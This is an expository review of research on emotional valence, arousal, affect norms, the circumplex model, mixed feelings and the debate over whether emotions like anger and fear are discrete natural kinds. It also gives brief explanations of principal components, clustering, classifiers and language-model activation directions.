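# Valence and the Limits of Fine-Grained Emotion Categories

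## What is being compared: broad feeling and named emotions

Valence is how positive or negative a feeling, a stimulus or a judgement is. Emotion words make finer distinctions. "Anger", "fear" and "shame", for example, name different negative feelings. A person can be sure of the valence of her feeling without being sure which emotion it is. A woman whose manager has just picked apart her work in front of colleagues might know that she feels bad, and that she is keyed up rather than listless, but be unable to say whether she is angry with the manager, afraid for her job or ashamed of the work.

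She may be in a definite state, such as anger, and fail to recognise it. Or she may have an unpleasant, agitated feeling that is not yet any of the three kinds, and that will count as anger only once she settles on the manager as its cause. Her own report cannot show which explanation is right, because she would say the same thing in either case.

Researchers therefore compare the ratings of many people, the vocabularies of different languages and the feelings that children can tell apart. They also record heart rate and brain activity, and have recently begun to examine the internal activity of language models, the AI systems that produce text. They look for distinctions that recur across methods, people and systems. If a distinction between anger and fear appeared only in English questionnaires, it might reflect English vocabulary. That explanation would be much weaker if the distinction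 also appeared in bodily recordings from speakers of unrelated languages. Repeated findings are stronger evidence when their sources are more independent. A language model learns from human writing, so a match between its internal activity and human questionnaires may have a single origin.

### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the general class of feelings and evaluative states, including moods and emotions. Psychologists often choose the word out of caution because, as Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) explain in *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, it lets them mention someone's state without settling what kind of state it is. Rust (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, notes that one popular psychology textbook treats "affect" and "emotion" as interchangeable, while other schemes make affect the wider class. According to Rust, nearly everyone accepts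 that affective states are pleasant or unpleasant. For example, seeing a film that makes you cry counts as an affective state, but seeing an unremarkable chair usually does not.

Rust starts from the textbook definition of an emotion as an immediate positive or negative response to a thought or an event, made up of bodily changes, behaviour and feelings. An emotion is usually about something, whereas a mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and has no obvious trigger. The 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual compared emotions to the weather and moods to the climate. The comparison conveys the difference in duration, but researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two. Some do so by how long they last, others by whether they have an object, and others treat a mood as something like a running average of recent emotional episodes. One of the American Psychological Association's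 two current definitions of mood is a short-lived emotional state.

The psychologist James Russell's term for the woman's condition after the meeting is core affect. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, defines it as a bodily and neural state that a person can notice as a simple feeling, a blend of pleasure or displeasure with some degree of activation. He compares it to felt temperature, because you can notice that you are hot before you have an explanation for it. A person always has some core affect, and it can change without her knowing why, because she has no direct access to the causes. The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* gives the example of feeling down for no known reason. In Russell's account, an emotional episode can begin when the person attributes the feeling to something, as the woman would if she concluded that the manager had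 treated her unfairly.

This makes core affect an ingredient of emotion, but it doesn't imply that emotion is nothing more. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau point out that most theorists who describe feelings by a few dimensions have claimed that affect is necessary for emotion, but not that it is sufficient. Good evidence for valence would therefore leave open what else anger contains.

An emotion category is the class of instances that people group under one emotion word. These instances can differ greatly. Russell describes an imaginary woman, Alice, who freezes when she is afraid of falling, speeds towards the airport when she is afraid of missing a flight, and buys bonds when she is afraid that share prices will drop. English speakers readily call all of these "fear", but we cannot tell from this usage whether they also share a discrete state, with consistent features of its own and a boundary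 separating it from neighbouring states.

Some of these words also raise the question of consciousness. Rust describes some researchers who reserve "emotion" for consciously felt states and speak only of affective states in animals. The review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses "affect" and "valenced states" for animal states that resemble human ones, whether or not the animal experiences them. So a paper can report valence in a rat or in software without claiming that either one feels anything.

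### Valence and arousal

Arousal is how activated or calm a feeling is, whatever its valence. Relaxation and excitement are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Distress is about as activated as excitement but is unpleasant. Valence and arousal are the axes of the circumplex, a circular arrangement of emotion words. According to the word-rating study *Investigating the roles of age, sex, depression, and anxiety*, researchers using this framework measure valence on a two-sided scale, from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, and arousal on a one-sided scale, from low to high.

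Although valence and arousal are given as two numbers, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau treat them as features of a single state. On their view, nobody feels pleasant without also being activated to some degree, just as a musical note cannot have a pitch without a loudness. Arousal's standing is somewhat less secure than valence's. *Conscious experience and emotion* builds on both but acknowledges that some psychologists doubt arousal is a basic part of core affect.

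Valence can belong to a person or to a thing, and many apparent disagreements come from confusing the two. In Russell's example, a bear steps into Alice's path. "Upset" describes Alice's core affect, while "upsetting" describes the bear's affective quality, meaning its capacity to change how someone feels. People can judge a thing's affective quality without their own feelings changing. For example, a pathologist may rate a photograph of a wound as very unpleasant and feel much as before.

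People can interpret even a plain scale from "positive" to "negative" differently. In the experiment on short tones reported in *Preattentive processing of emotional musical tones*, some participants took the scale to run from pleasant to unpleasant and others from happy to sad. Sad music can be very pleasant, so participants using different interpretations can place the same tone at opposite ends. The experimenters interpreted their valence ratings with caution.

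### Affect norms

Much of the later evidence uses affect norms, which are average human ratings of words for valence, arousal and sometimes dominance (how much control or power the word conveys). The best-known early set, the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), dates from 1999 and covers about a thousand words. Its raters marked their answers on rows of drawn figures, and the valence row ran from a smiling figure to a frowning one. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* reports that they rated "anger" low on valence, high on arousal and in the middle on dominance.

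Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, extended the method to most of the well-known content words of English. They recruited US residents through an online work platform and gave each one about 350 words to rate on one dimension. They asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word on a scale from 1 to 9, working quickly and giving their first reaction. The final data came from 1,827 raters, and most words received between 18 and 30 ratings per dimension. The valence scale ran from happy at 1 to unhappy at 9, and some people evidently read it backwards, reporting that words such as "jail" made them very happy. Warriner and colleagues flipped the ratings in the 9 per cent of completed lists that ran opposite to everyone else's. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*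 (2024) reports that "happiness" and "vacation" scored around 8.5 for valence, while "grain", "calm" and "dull" had the lowest arousal.

*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) is a larger set, with scores for about 55,000 English words and phrases, and its raters answered a different question. For the newer entries, they judged what feelings a term is often associated with, following instructions to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. The scores for the roughly 20,000 older entries came from a comparative method called best–worst scaling, in which a rater sees four words at a time and picks the highest and the lowest on the dimension. A word's score depends on how often raters pick it as the highest and how often as the lowest.

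Both projects report split-half reliability. The analyst randomly divides each word's ratings into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two sets of averages across all the words. A result of 1 means perfect consistency, and random answers would give about 0. Warriner and colleagues obtained 0.91 for valence, 0.77 for dominance and 0.69 for arousal. Mohammad obtained 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98 respectively. Mohammad's figures are higher, probably in part because people agree more readily about what others would say than about what they feel. Mohammad also discarded raters who gave wrong answers to too many questions with predetermined answers. A high figure in either project describes averages, which can be stable even when individuals differ a good deal.

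The norms have some other properties that matter when researchers use them as a yardstick:

- They describe words. A low valence score for "funeral" says nothing about how a particular mourner feels.
- "Positive" covers several things. Mohammad's instructions list pleasure, goodness, superiority and health together, and Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, who collected ratings of 5,553 words, define valence as value or worth.
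- The dimensions are not independent. Warriner and colleagues found that very positive and very negative words are both more arousing than neutral ones, and that valence and dominance rise together. *Ousiometrics* (2021) proposes replacing the three axes with power, danger and structure for this reason.
- Some newer scores do not come from people. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* obtained valence and arousal estimates from ChatGPT-4o, and anyone who tested a language model against such scores would be comparing one model with another.

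### Components, clusters and classifiers

Norms represent a word as a short list of numbers. On scales from −1 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance, *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment as (0.75, 0.22, 0.564) and sadness as (−0.896, −0.424, −0.672). Each list is a point in three-dimensional space. An hour of someone's mood ratings or a brain scan is also a list of numbers, only longer, so the same few statistical tools work for all of them.

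Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Suppose someone rates her anger and fear on a hundred occasions, and an analyst rescales the two ratings to have the same spread and plots each occasion as a point. If both ratings tend to rise on bad days, the points stretch along the diagonal. This diagonal is the first principal component, PC1. A point's position on it amounts to the sum of the two ratings, which reflects how bad the occasion was overall. PC2 lies at right angles to PC1 and amounts to the difference between the ratings, which reflects whether she was more angry or more afraid. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a component's variance share is the portion of the total variance that lies along it. For two ratings with a positive correlation *r*, PC1's share is (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of 0.6 gives PC1 80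 per cent and PC2 20 per cent.

The 20 per cent in this example is the entire difference between anger and fear. That difference might be noise or it might be real, and the share doesn't show which. The share also depends on which ratings the analyst includes. Ten ratings that all correlate at 0.6 give PC1 only 64 per cent, but that is a more lopsided result than the 80 per cent here, because ten unrelated ratings would give each component about 10 per cent and two unrelated ratings would give each 50. To call PC1 "valence", the analyst has to check it against something else, often affect norms, because a list of only unpleasant words might well produce a PC1 that reflects something other than valence.

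Cluster analysis sorts points into groups whose members lie close together. In one common version, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, say five. The program places five centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats until nothing changes. Closeness alone cannot settle the number, because the best possible fit improves as clusters are added and becomes perfect when every point has its own. The analyst can check, for example, whether points lie much closer to their own group than to the next one, or whether the same groups reappear in a fresh sample, but these checks can disagree. The program will also return five clusters from a smooth, even cloud with no gaps. A cluster full of fear words therefore shows that those words lie near one another, but not that a boundary separates them from other words.

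A classification program receives examples labelled "anger", "fear" and so on, learns a rule for predicting the label from the numbers, and then labels new examples. Accuracy is the proportion it labels correctly, and chance is the accuracy it would reach without using the numbers. With five equally common emotions, chance is 20 per cent. A program that gets 30 out of 100 independent test cases right is probably doing better than chance, which would give 20 on average with a standard deviation of 4, but it still gets 70 wrong. If 60 per cent of the examples are labelled "sadness", a program can reach 60 per cent accuracy by always answering "sadness".

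Above-chance accuracy can also come from valence alone. If six emotions are equally common, three pleasant and three unpleasant, a program that detects only whether a state is pleasant and guesses among the three emotions that match will be right a third of the time, double the chance rate of one in six. Finding out whether the program can tell anger from fear requires looking at its mistakes or testing it on emotions of the same valence.

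### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer adjusts a token's list by adding numbers calculated from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, so "bank" ends up with a different list after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last layer's output to calculate probabilities for the next token. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are the model's activations there, and they define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is specified by one weight for each number in the list. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how far the point lies along that direction. For example,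 an analyst could average the activations for cheerful passages and subtract the average for gloomy ones to get a direction that can score any new passage. Emotion vectors are directions of this general kind, and researchers compute each one from text expressing one labelled emotion.

The subtraction would produce a direction from any two piles of text, so the label on a direction comes from whoever sorted the piles. One way to check a label is to compare the direction with others whose meaning is better established. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) does this in an embedding space, a space of numerical representations in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. It treats psychological constructs as directions and measures how far each one points along valence, arousal and dominance. The method can use a reference axis only if that axis is clearly represented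 in the space.

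## Valence as a psychological concept

Psychologists were scoring words along numerical axes decades before there were language models to examine. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate a concept such as "mother" or "war" on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, like good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. The ratings overlap heavily, because people who call something good usually call it pleasant as well. Osgood's group used factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to reduce dozens of scales to three main factors, which they named evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation was the largest factor. The valence, dominance and arousal scores in today's affect norms derive from these three.

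The semantic differential measured what concepts mean to people, so its large evaluation factor leaves open how feelings are organised.

### The circumplex and core affect

*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) proposed arranging feelings in a circle. At the time, most psychologists treated sadness, anxiety, anger, elation and similar feelings as six to twelve independent quantities. Russell thought two dimensions would account for most of the variation in feelings. He chose 28 words, from "delighted" to "droopy", and mapped them in several ways.

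In the first task, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and then placed the category names around a circle, with opposite feelings across from each other. Ten of them produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into piles of similar feelings. Russell analysed their sorting with multidimensional scaling, which places words on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The measure of misfit fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three, so he used two. For a third map, he used ratings of each word for pleasure and arousal. Each map accounted for about 95 per cent of the variance in each of the others.

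The earlier parts of the study concerned only words. For the last part, 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. Russell rescaled each student's ratings to the same mean and spread, because some people agree with almost any adjective. The first two principal components of the 28 words accounted for 45.8 per cent of the variance, and the words again fell roughly in a circle. Three further components added 13.1 per cent. When Russell rotated all five to make them easier to interpret, one consisted of "angry" and "annoyed", and another set "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid" against "bored". He showed that the five were correlated and that two dimensions could represent them fairly well. But "angry" and "afraid" are neighbours on the circle, so the two dimensions capture little of whatever separates them in people's reports.

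The data do not determine the names of the axes either. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves every word in the same place, but one axis then runs from depression to excitement and the other from contentment to distress. Russell regarded the two descriptions as complementary.

Maps of emotion words based on their meanings look much like maps based on people's reports of their own feelings, possibly because the questionnaires mostly measure meaning. A student who ticks "happy" also ticks "delighted" because both words fit the same state. Russell accepted that this happens, but he also argued that people have already used their ordinary concepts of emotion to interpret a feeling by the time they experience it. In his 2003 account of core affect, a concept he and Lisa Feldman Barrett introduced in 1999, the simple feeling instead comes first and the interpretation follows. The circumplex data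 are compatible with either order, since every participant answered in words.

### One scale or two

According to this theory, a person's core affect is at a single point on the circle at any moment, so nobody can feel good and bad at once. In its simplest version, the theory also implies that the correlation between two feelings is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours correlate positively, feelings a quarter-turn apart do not correlate, and opposites correlate at −1.

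For years the best-known evidence against this was that questionnaire scores for "positive affect" and "negative affect" hardly correlate. Much of that evidence came from scales based on the work of David Watson and Auke Tellegen, who in 1985 drew nearly the same circle with the axes turned by 45 degrees. One axis runs up to excitement and the other to distress. The textbook chapter *Positive Emotions* lists words such as "drowsy", "dull" and "sluggish" at the low end of the positive axis; "sad" is elsewhere on the circle. Watson and Tellegen's group later renamed the axes positive and negative activation to prevent confusion.

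Those scores are compatible with a single valence scale. If *V* is valence and *A* is arousal, positive activation is (*A* + *V*)/√2 and negative activation is (*A* − *V*)/√2. Their covariance is half the variance of *A* minus half the variance of *V*. If people vary as much in arousal as in valence, the covariance is zero, even though *V* is one scale on which good excludes bad. The same equations explain an experiment in which people who imagined winning the lottery rose in positive activation without falling in negative activation. If imagining the win raises valence and arousal equally, *A* − *V* doesn't change.

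Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, reconciled the two sets of findings by accounting for activation, measurement error, and the choice of words. Researchers on the other side of the debate largely agreed about valence itself. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999) reports that the circumplex does not fit mood ratings closely, but that pleasant–unpleasant is its only completely bipolar dimension.

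The answer format can make a neutral mood look like mixed feelings. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) describes a study in which Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points in between. Everyone gave the lowest of these a negative label, such as "sad", and most put neutral near the middle. So a person in a neutral mood may mark the middle of both a happiness scale and a sadness scale. To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked "Do you feel happy?" and asked how happy only if the answer was yes. With that format, 11 per cent of their participants reported being both happy and sad.

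The format also changes the correlation to expect from a single dimension. Suppose feelings follow a bell curve centred on neutral. Happiness is scored as the distance above neutral and sadness as the distance below, with each scored as zero otherwise. No one scores above zero on both, yet the correlation between the two scores is only −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47. Russell and Carroll (1999) made this point central to their defence of a single dimension. Earlier critics had taken any correlation much weaker than −1 as evidence of two dimensions, but the correlation to expect from one dimension depends on the format, the words and the period people are asked about.

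In their 1994 evaluative space model, John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson propose that two systems underlie feelings, one that responds to what is nourishing or attractive and another that responds to threat. Usually activity in one rises as activity in the other falls, but either can also change alone, and both can rise or fall together. Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with rats, which make the facial movements of eating and of rejecting in quick succession when given a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. That is good evidence for two systems, but rapid alternation doesn't show that the rats have two feelings at once. Cacioppo and Berntson expect joint activation to be unpleasant, unstable and often brief, since an animal cannot approach and flee at the same time.

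Larsen and colleagues went looking for moments at which people might nevertheless feel both. They used Carroll and Russell's strict question format on three occasions:

| Occasion | People analysed | Happy and sad, comparison group | Happy and sad, bittersweet occasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before or after the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp | 177 | 10% | 44% |
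| A typical day or the day of moving out of a student dormitory | 192 | 16% | 54% |
| A typical day or graduation day | 115 | 20% | 50% |

Reports of feeling calm and tense together, or excited and depressed, did not become more common, as they should have if people had simply become more willing to say yes. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss as careless answering, and it contradicts the claim that any happiness rules out sadness.

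It is less clear whether feeling happy and sad together contradicts a single valence scale. The film survey also asked about "pleased" and "displeased", which lie almost exactly where "happy" and "sad" do on the circle. Only 6 per cent of people reported feeling both before the film, and 8 per cent did after it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people may not think of "displeased" as an emotional state, or that they used the pair to judge the film. Alternatively, the viewers' state may have resembled both happiness and sadness without being pleasant and unpleasant at once. The students moving out do not help settle the question, because they rated themselves as low on "bittersweet" as on an ordinary day. The graduates did feel more bittersweet than their comparison group.

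Defenders of the single scale have two further replies. The first is that viewers can judge that a film has delightful and terrible parts while having only one feeling about it, and may report that judgement when asked "how do you feel?" straight after a powerful film. The second is that people may switch quickly between good and bad feelings and remember the switching as a mixture. To test the second reply, Larsen and McGraw later had viewers hold down one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad. Viewers held both down for longer during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. But switching could also explain this result, because people who switch often will have more moments with both buttons down, and the control clip, a happy part followed by a sad part, gave viewers perhaps one chance to switch. In some of these experiments, most viewers never reported a mixture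 for even a second of a clip lasting nearly 20 minutes.

Reports of mixed feelings also vary with age. In *Children's Understanding and Experience of Mixed Emotions*, children aged 5 to 12 watched a father and daughter's farewell in an animated film, and the older ones more often reported mixed feelings. The older children may have felt something the younger ones did not, or they may have reported mixed feelings more often because they understood that feelings can be mixed.

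The two camps are closer than their diagrams suggest. Both expect people to feel either good or bad most of the time, and separate positive and negative systems could still produce a single feeling. They disagree about the few moments when people may feel good and bad at once, which the available questionnaires measure rather imprecisely.

### Valence and arousal

The number of scales used to measure valence also affects how arousal relates to it. In *How are you feeling?* (2013), when people rated valence on one scale from negative to positive, their ratings were largely separate from their arousal. When they rated pleasant and unpleasant feeling on two scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to their reported arousal. Someone who marks neutral on a single scale may feel nothing, or may have strong pleasant and unpleasant feelings at once, and is likely to be aroused only in the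 second case.

If arousal were simply the strength of a good or bad feeling, a graph of arousal against valence would be a V with its point at neutral. The word norms have roughly this shape. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (2013), Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues tested whether feelings do too by comparing several possible relations in eight data sets, each with between 80 and 1,417 participants. One relation was a symmetric V, arousal = *a* + *b*|valence|. Others let the two arms of the V start at different heights or rise at different rates.

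Some form of V-shaped relation between valence and arousal fitted best in seven of the eight data sets, but the V was usually shallow. Valence accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in arousal across the average ratings of 956 photographs. The figure was 6 per cent among 1,331 students describing their current feelings, and about 1 per cent in two studies that prompted people at random moments of daily life. The photographs may exaggerate the relation because collections of emotional pictures contain few that are exciting but neutral, or calm but very pleasant. When 131 students rated 16 photographs that evenly covered the possible combinations of valence and arousal, the V disappeared and a line sloping slightly upward fitted better.

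People differed so much that the average describes few of them. Some became more aroused as they felt better, some as they felt worse, and for others the two were barely related. In a comparison of five places, the V was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. Kuppens and colleagues, who include Russell and Barrett, conclude that all combinations of valence and arousal can occur. Deep contentment, for example, is intense but calm, so we cannot treat arousal as a measure of how strongly someone feels good or bad, though a good deal of research has done so.

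### More than two dimensions

Russell left Osgood's potency factor out of the circumplex, even though he found a dimension of dominance in some of his own data. He thought dominance described what people believe about the causes or consequences of an emotion, not the emotion itself.

Fontaine (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, used a wider definition. Fontaine's team analysed how far 144 features applied to the meaning of emotion words in three languages. The features covered six aspects of emotion: appraisals of events, bodily changes, expressions, tendencies to act, subjective experience and attempts at regulation. The team needed four dimensions to represent the similarities and differences among the words: in order of importance, pleasantness, power or control, arousal, and unpredictability. Testa, Triantafyllopoulou and Galati (2016), in *The dimensions of emotional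 meaning in modern Greek*, report that a later project, which used 24 emotion terms and 142 features with speakers of 23 languages, found the same four dimensions in the same order.

Power also emerged in Testa and colleagues' own study, which did not use a list of features. Greek speakers picked 33 typical emotion words from a dictionary, and 30 others rated how similar each pair was in meaning. Three dimensions fitted the ratings well, and power was at least as important as arousal. This helps answer the objection that power appears only because researchers use lists with many questions about control.

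Russell's students had also judged similarity, but their judgements had produced two dimensions. The choice of words may explain the difference. Russell's 28 words included "sleepy", "tired", "droopy", "calm" and "relaxed", which many people would not call emotions and which widened the list's range of arousal. Of the Greek words, 70 per cent were negative, and a list with many kinds of distress can better show what distinguishes them. Valence has been less sensitive to the choice of words. In six Latin-derived languages that Testa and colleagues review, its weight was between 0.75 and 0.85, while the order of power and arousal varied between languages.

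Using only two dimensions also loses more information about some emotions than others. When students in the United States, Switzerland and Indonesia judged the meaning of 80 emotion terms, two dimensions represented words for joy and sadness about as well as four did, but words for anger and surprise needed all four. Power helps to separate anger from fear, since an angry person typically feels more able to act against the source of the trouble. If that sense of power is part of anger, the circumplex leaves out part of the emotion. Russell holds instead that it is a belief that accompanies anger. On that view, the circumplex is a complete map of core affect but was not meant to map emotions. Others propose more than four dimensions, including Cochrane in *Eight dimensions for the emotions*.

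### What can be positive or negative

The first of these dimensions, valence, combines several features. In ratings gathered by the feature method, it correlates at more than 0.9 with feeling good, with good consequences for the person, with smiling, and with wanting the situation to last, and at almost 0.9 with wanting to be close to people or things. These features vary together so reliably across most emotion words that one number can represent them all.

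Anger is the awkward exception. The woman in the earlier example, whose manager criticized her work in detail, might become either afraid or angry.

| What is positive or negative | If she is afraid | If she is angry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stimulus | Harsh criticism, which is unwelcome | The same criticism |
| Her appraisal | A threat that she can do little about | An unfair act that she may be able to answer |
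| Her feeling | Unpleasant | Unpleasant, perhaps with some relish at the thought of replying |
| What she tends to do | Keep away from the manager | Go and confront the manager |
| The social worth of the emotion | Colleagues may think her timid or prudent | Colleagues may think her rude or brave |

"Valence" can refer to how an emotion feels or to whether it involves approach or avoidance. Anger is grouped with fear in the first sense but with enthusiasm in the second. The term entered English psychology in 1935 with translations of Kurt Lewin, who used it for an object's power to attract or repel. Theorists of core affect use it to mean a feeling instead.

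Aristotle described the relish listed in the table when he wrote in the *Rhetoric* that a certain pleasure accompanies anger, from the expectation of revenge. But enjoying a fantasy of revenge doesn't make the insult pleasant, and the pleasure and displeasure may well alternate rather than occur together. Anger is therefore weaker evidence of mixed feelings than it first seems. It is much stronger evidence against equating bad feeling with avoidance, because the tendency to confront someone remains even when the anger is wholly unpleasant.

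An emotion's social worth varies independently of the other senses of valence. Many people approve of guilt in someone who has done wrong, even though it hurts, and disapprove of pleasure at a rival's misfortune. A rater who marks "anger" as negative because good people control their tempers is making a moral judgment. Mohammad's instructions, which group pleasure with goodness, do little to prevent this.

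### Is valence one property?

In *On "Positive" and "Negative" Emotions* (2002), Robert Solomon and Lori Stone argue that we should stop dividing emotions into positive and negative because the division runs together several contrasts, including pleasure and pain, virtue and vice, and what is good or bad for one's health. The same emotion can be positive in one of these contrasts and negative in another. On their view, calling anger negative leaves out most of what matters about it, such as whom it concerns and whether it is justified.

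In *Appraising Valence* (2005), Giovanna Colombetti separates two complaints about valence. The first is that researchers often infer the valence of a whole emotion from the valence of one aspect, such as behaviour. They can easily correct this by stating which aspect they measured, as in the table above. The second is that even a single aspect may not divide into two exclusive opposites, which more careful labelling would not fix. If the film audiences really felt good and bad together, the second complaint applies to feeling itself, where the case for a single scale is strongest.

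Louis Charland defended valence in the same year. He proposed that it distinguishes emotion from other mental activity, so a science of emotion cannot do without it. But he also argued that the valence of an experience can be indeterminate until the person attends to it and evaluates it. The angry woman may have no settled answer to "pleasant or unpleasant?" before someone asks. She might attend to the insult and answer "unpleasant", or attend to the reply she is composing and hesitate. If Charland is right, rating an experience partly determines its valence, and two questionnaires could produce different results without either being wrong. Valence would remain central to emotion, but measurements of it would be less reliable.

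In *Valence and Value* (2018), Peter Carruthers makes the stronger claim that pains, pleasures, moods, emotions and desires all share valence, a single natural kind with a common role in motivating action. On his account, valence represents how good or bad something is without needing words or concepts. Such a view is appealing partly because people can choose between very unlike things, such as a painful dental appointment now and the fear of a worse one later, which suggests that they use a common scale. Anger's tendency to motivate approach is also less of a problem for this view, because a bad feeling can motivate whatever action seems likely to remove its cause, which may be confronting the manager. But the argument from choice supports a common scale only at the point of decision, and doesn't establish that the pain and the fear already shared a single quality beforehand.

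In *Levels of valence* (2013), Vera Shuman, David Sander and Klaus Scherer try to account for both mixed feelings and a single scale of valence. They propose that people make separate evaluations, called micro-valences, of pleasantness, help or hindrance to their goals, power, fit with their self-image, and moral goodness. A macro-valence combines these into one value for comparing options. The woman's anger would be negative for her goals and positive for her power, and its moral valence would depend on whether she thinks answering back is right. Her feelings can therefore be mixed at the micro level and still be placed on a single scale at the macro level.

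This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, though partly because it rules out less. Shuman and colleagues leave how the levels connect to further research, and without a rule for combining the evaluations, almost any overall rating is possible. The weight given to each evaluation might even change with the occasion. The woman's anger could then count as negative when she fills in a mood questionnaire and as positive when she decides whether to walk back into the manager's office.

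## What would make an emotion a discrete state

Even if the valence of anger changes from one occasion to the next, anger might still be a discrete state, with a cause and bodily effects that distinguish it from every other emotion. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether anger has such a cause and such effects.

### Basic emotion theory

According to basic emotion theory, humans evolved a small number of separate emotions, each suited to a recurring problem such as escaping danger or coping with loss. Silvan Tomkins developed the modern version in the 1960s from Darwin's work on expression. On this view, each emotion has an "affect program", a mechanism that sets off coordinated changes in the face, voice and body.

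Paul Ekman worked out the theory's predictions in detail. He had believed that a pleasant–unpleasant scale could capture the differences among emotions, until he and others found that people in very different cultures put the same emotion labels on certain facial expressions. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) lists nine characteristics of a basic emotion. Three separate one emotion from another: a universal signal such as a facial expression, a pattern of bodily activity, and a typical kind of triggering event. The other six, such as quick onset and short duration, mostly separate emotions from moods and other affective states.

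If Ekman is right, the woman whose manager criticised her would be in a different bodily state if she were angry than if she were afraid. In anger, more blood goes to the hands to prepare for fighting. In fear, it goes to the large muscles to prepare for running. Ekman expects such patterns only where a particular movement helped our ancestors survive, so he was not troubled to find none for enjoyment or surprise. This exemption makes his prediction about the body harder to disprove than it looks. He made no exemption for the brain, writing that each emotion must have a pattern of brain activity that occurs in no other mental activity. He acknowledged that this claim went far beyond the data he had.

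The 1992 list leaves out how an emotion feels, because Ekman thought too little was known about how feelings relate to everything else. Under his theory, therefore, the woman can be angry in face, body and brain and still be unable to say what she feels.

Other basic emotion theorists drew up different lists, and *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions* (Scarantino and Griffiths, 2011) collects several of them. Carroll Izard listed interest, joy, sadness, anger, disgust and fear. He thought each emotion appears early in infancy, whereas Ekman thought an inherited emotion could appear later. Jaak Panksepp identified seven emotional networks in the brains of mammals, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. Ekman's list had grown to 15 emotions by 1999.

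In 1990 the psychologists Ortony and Turner objected that if basic emotions existed, researchers would not disagree so much about which emotions are basic. Scarantino and Griffiths reply that incomplete evidence would produce the same disagreement, and that some lists differ because researchers mean different things by "basic". Theorists also agree on at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust, according to *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023). Four of these five are unpleasant, so the claim that basic emotion theory captures more than valence depends largely on whether those four can be told apart.

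### The argument against natural kinds

The best-known attack on the theory came in 2006 from Barrett, in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Its members have something real in common, which may be a cluster of observable properties that reliably occur together or a shared underlying cause.
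2. Emotion researchers treat anger, sadness, fear, disgust and happiness as natural kinds. This is why someone who has measured only scowling feels free to report a finding about anger.
3. If anger is a cluster of properties, its parts should rise and fall together. An angry person's scowl, blood pressure, urge to hit and feeling of anger should all be stronger or weaker at the same time. Studies that measure two or three such responses have found anything from moderate correlations to none, and sometimes negative ones.
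4. If anger instead has its own underlying cause, that cause should leave distinctive traces in what people report, how they behave, or what their faces, bodies and brains do. Barrett finds some support for this in every area, but few distinctions that hold up from study to study.
5. Researchers can explain away each disappointing result. People hide their expressions, laboratory stimuli are weak and instruments are crude. But the same disappointment in every area has a simpler explanation, which is that the boundaries are not there.

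Barrett concludes that emotion categories may well not be natural kinds. She accepts that people feel angry, but argues that "she shouted because she was angry" may explain very little. She thinks psychologists should instead explain why people experience and perceive anger at all.

Part of the evidence for the third step is that faces, reports and bodily responses seem to correspond more closely for valence and intensity than for named emotions. In one study, facial behaviour matched people's ratings of their anger and sadness with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.52. Another study found 0.73 and 0.74 for amusement and sadness, but valence alone could have produced that match, because amusement is pleasant and sadness is not. For valence and intensity, the correspondence among the three kinds of response was between 0.76 and 0.90.

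The fourth step is weaker because it assumes that separate causes would produce separate patterns in the available measurements, which they may not. The same infection can give one patient a fever and another a cough. Barrett accepts that instances with a common cause need not look alike. That leaves the brain as the most direct place to look for the cause, and she described the imaging results of the time as preliminary. She also concentrated on evidence against natural kinds because others had already reviewed the evidence in favour. That is a reasonable way to challenge a popular theory, but we cannot judge the overall balance of evidence from her review alone.

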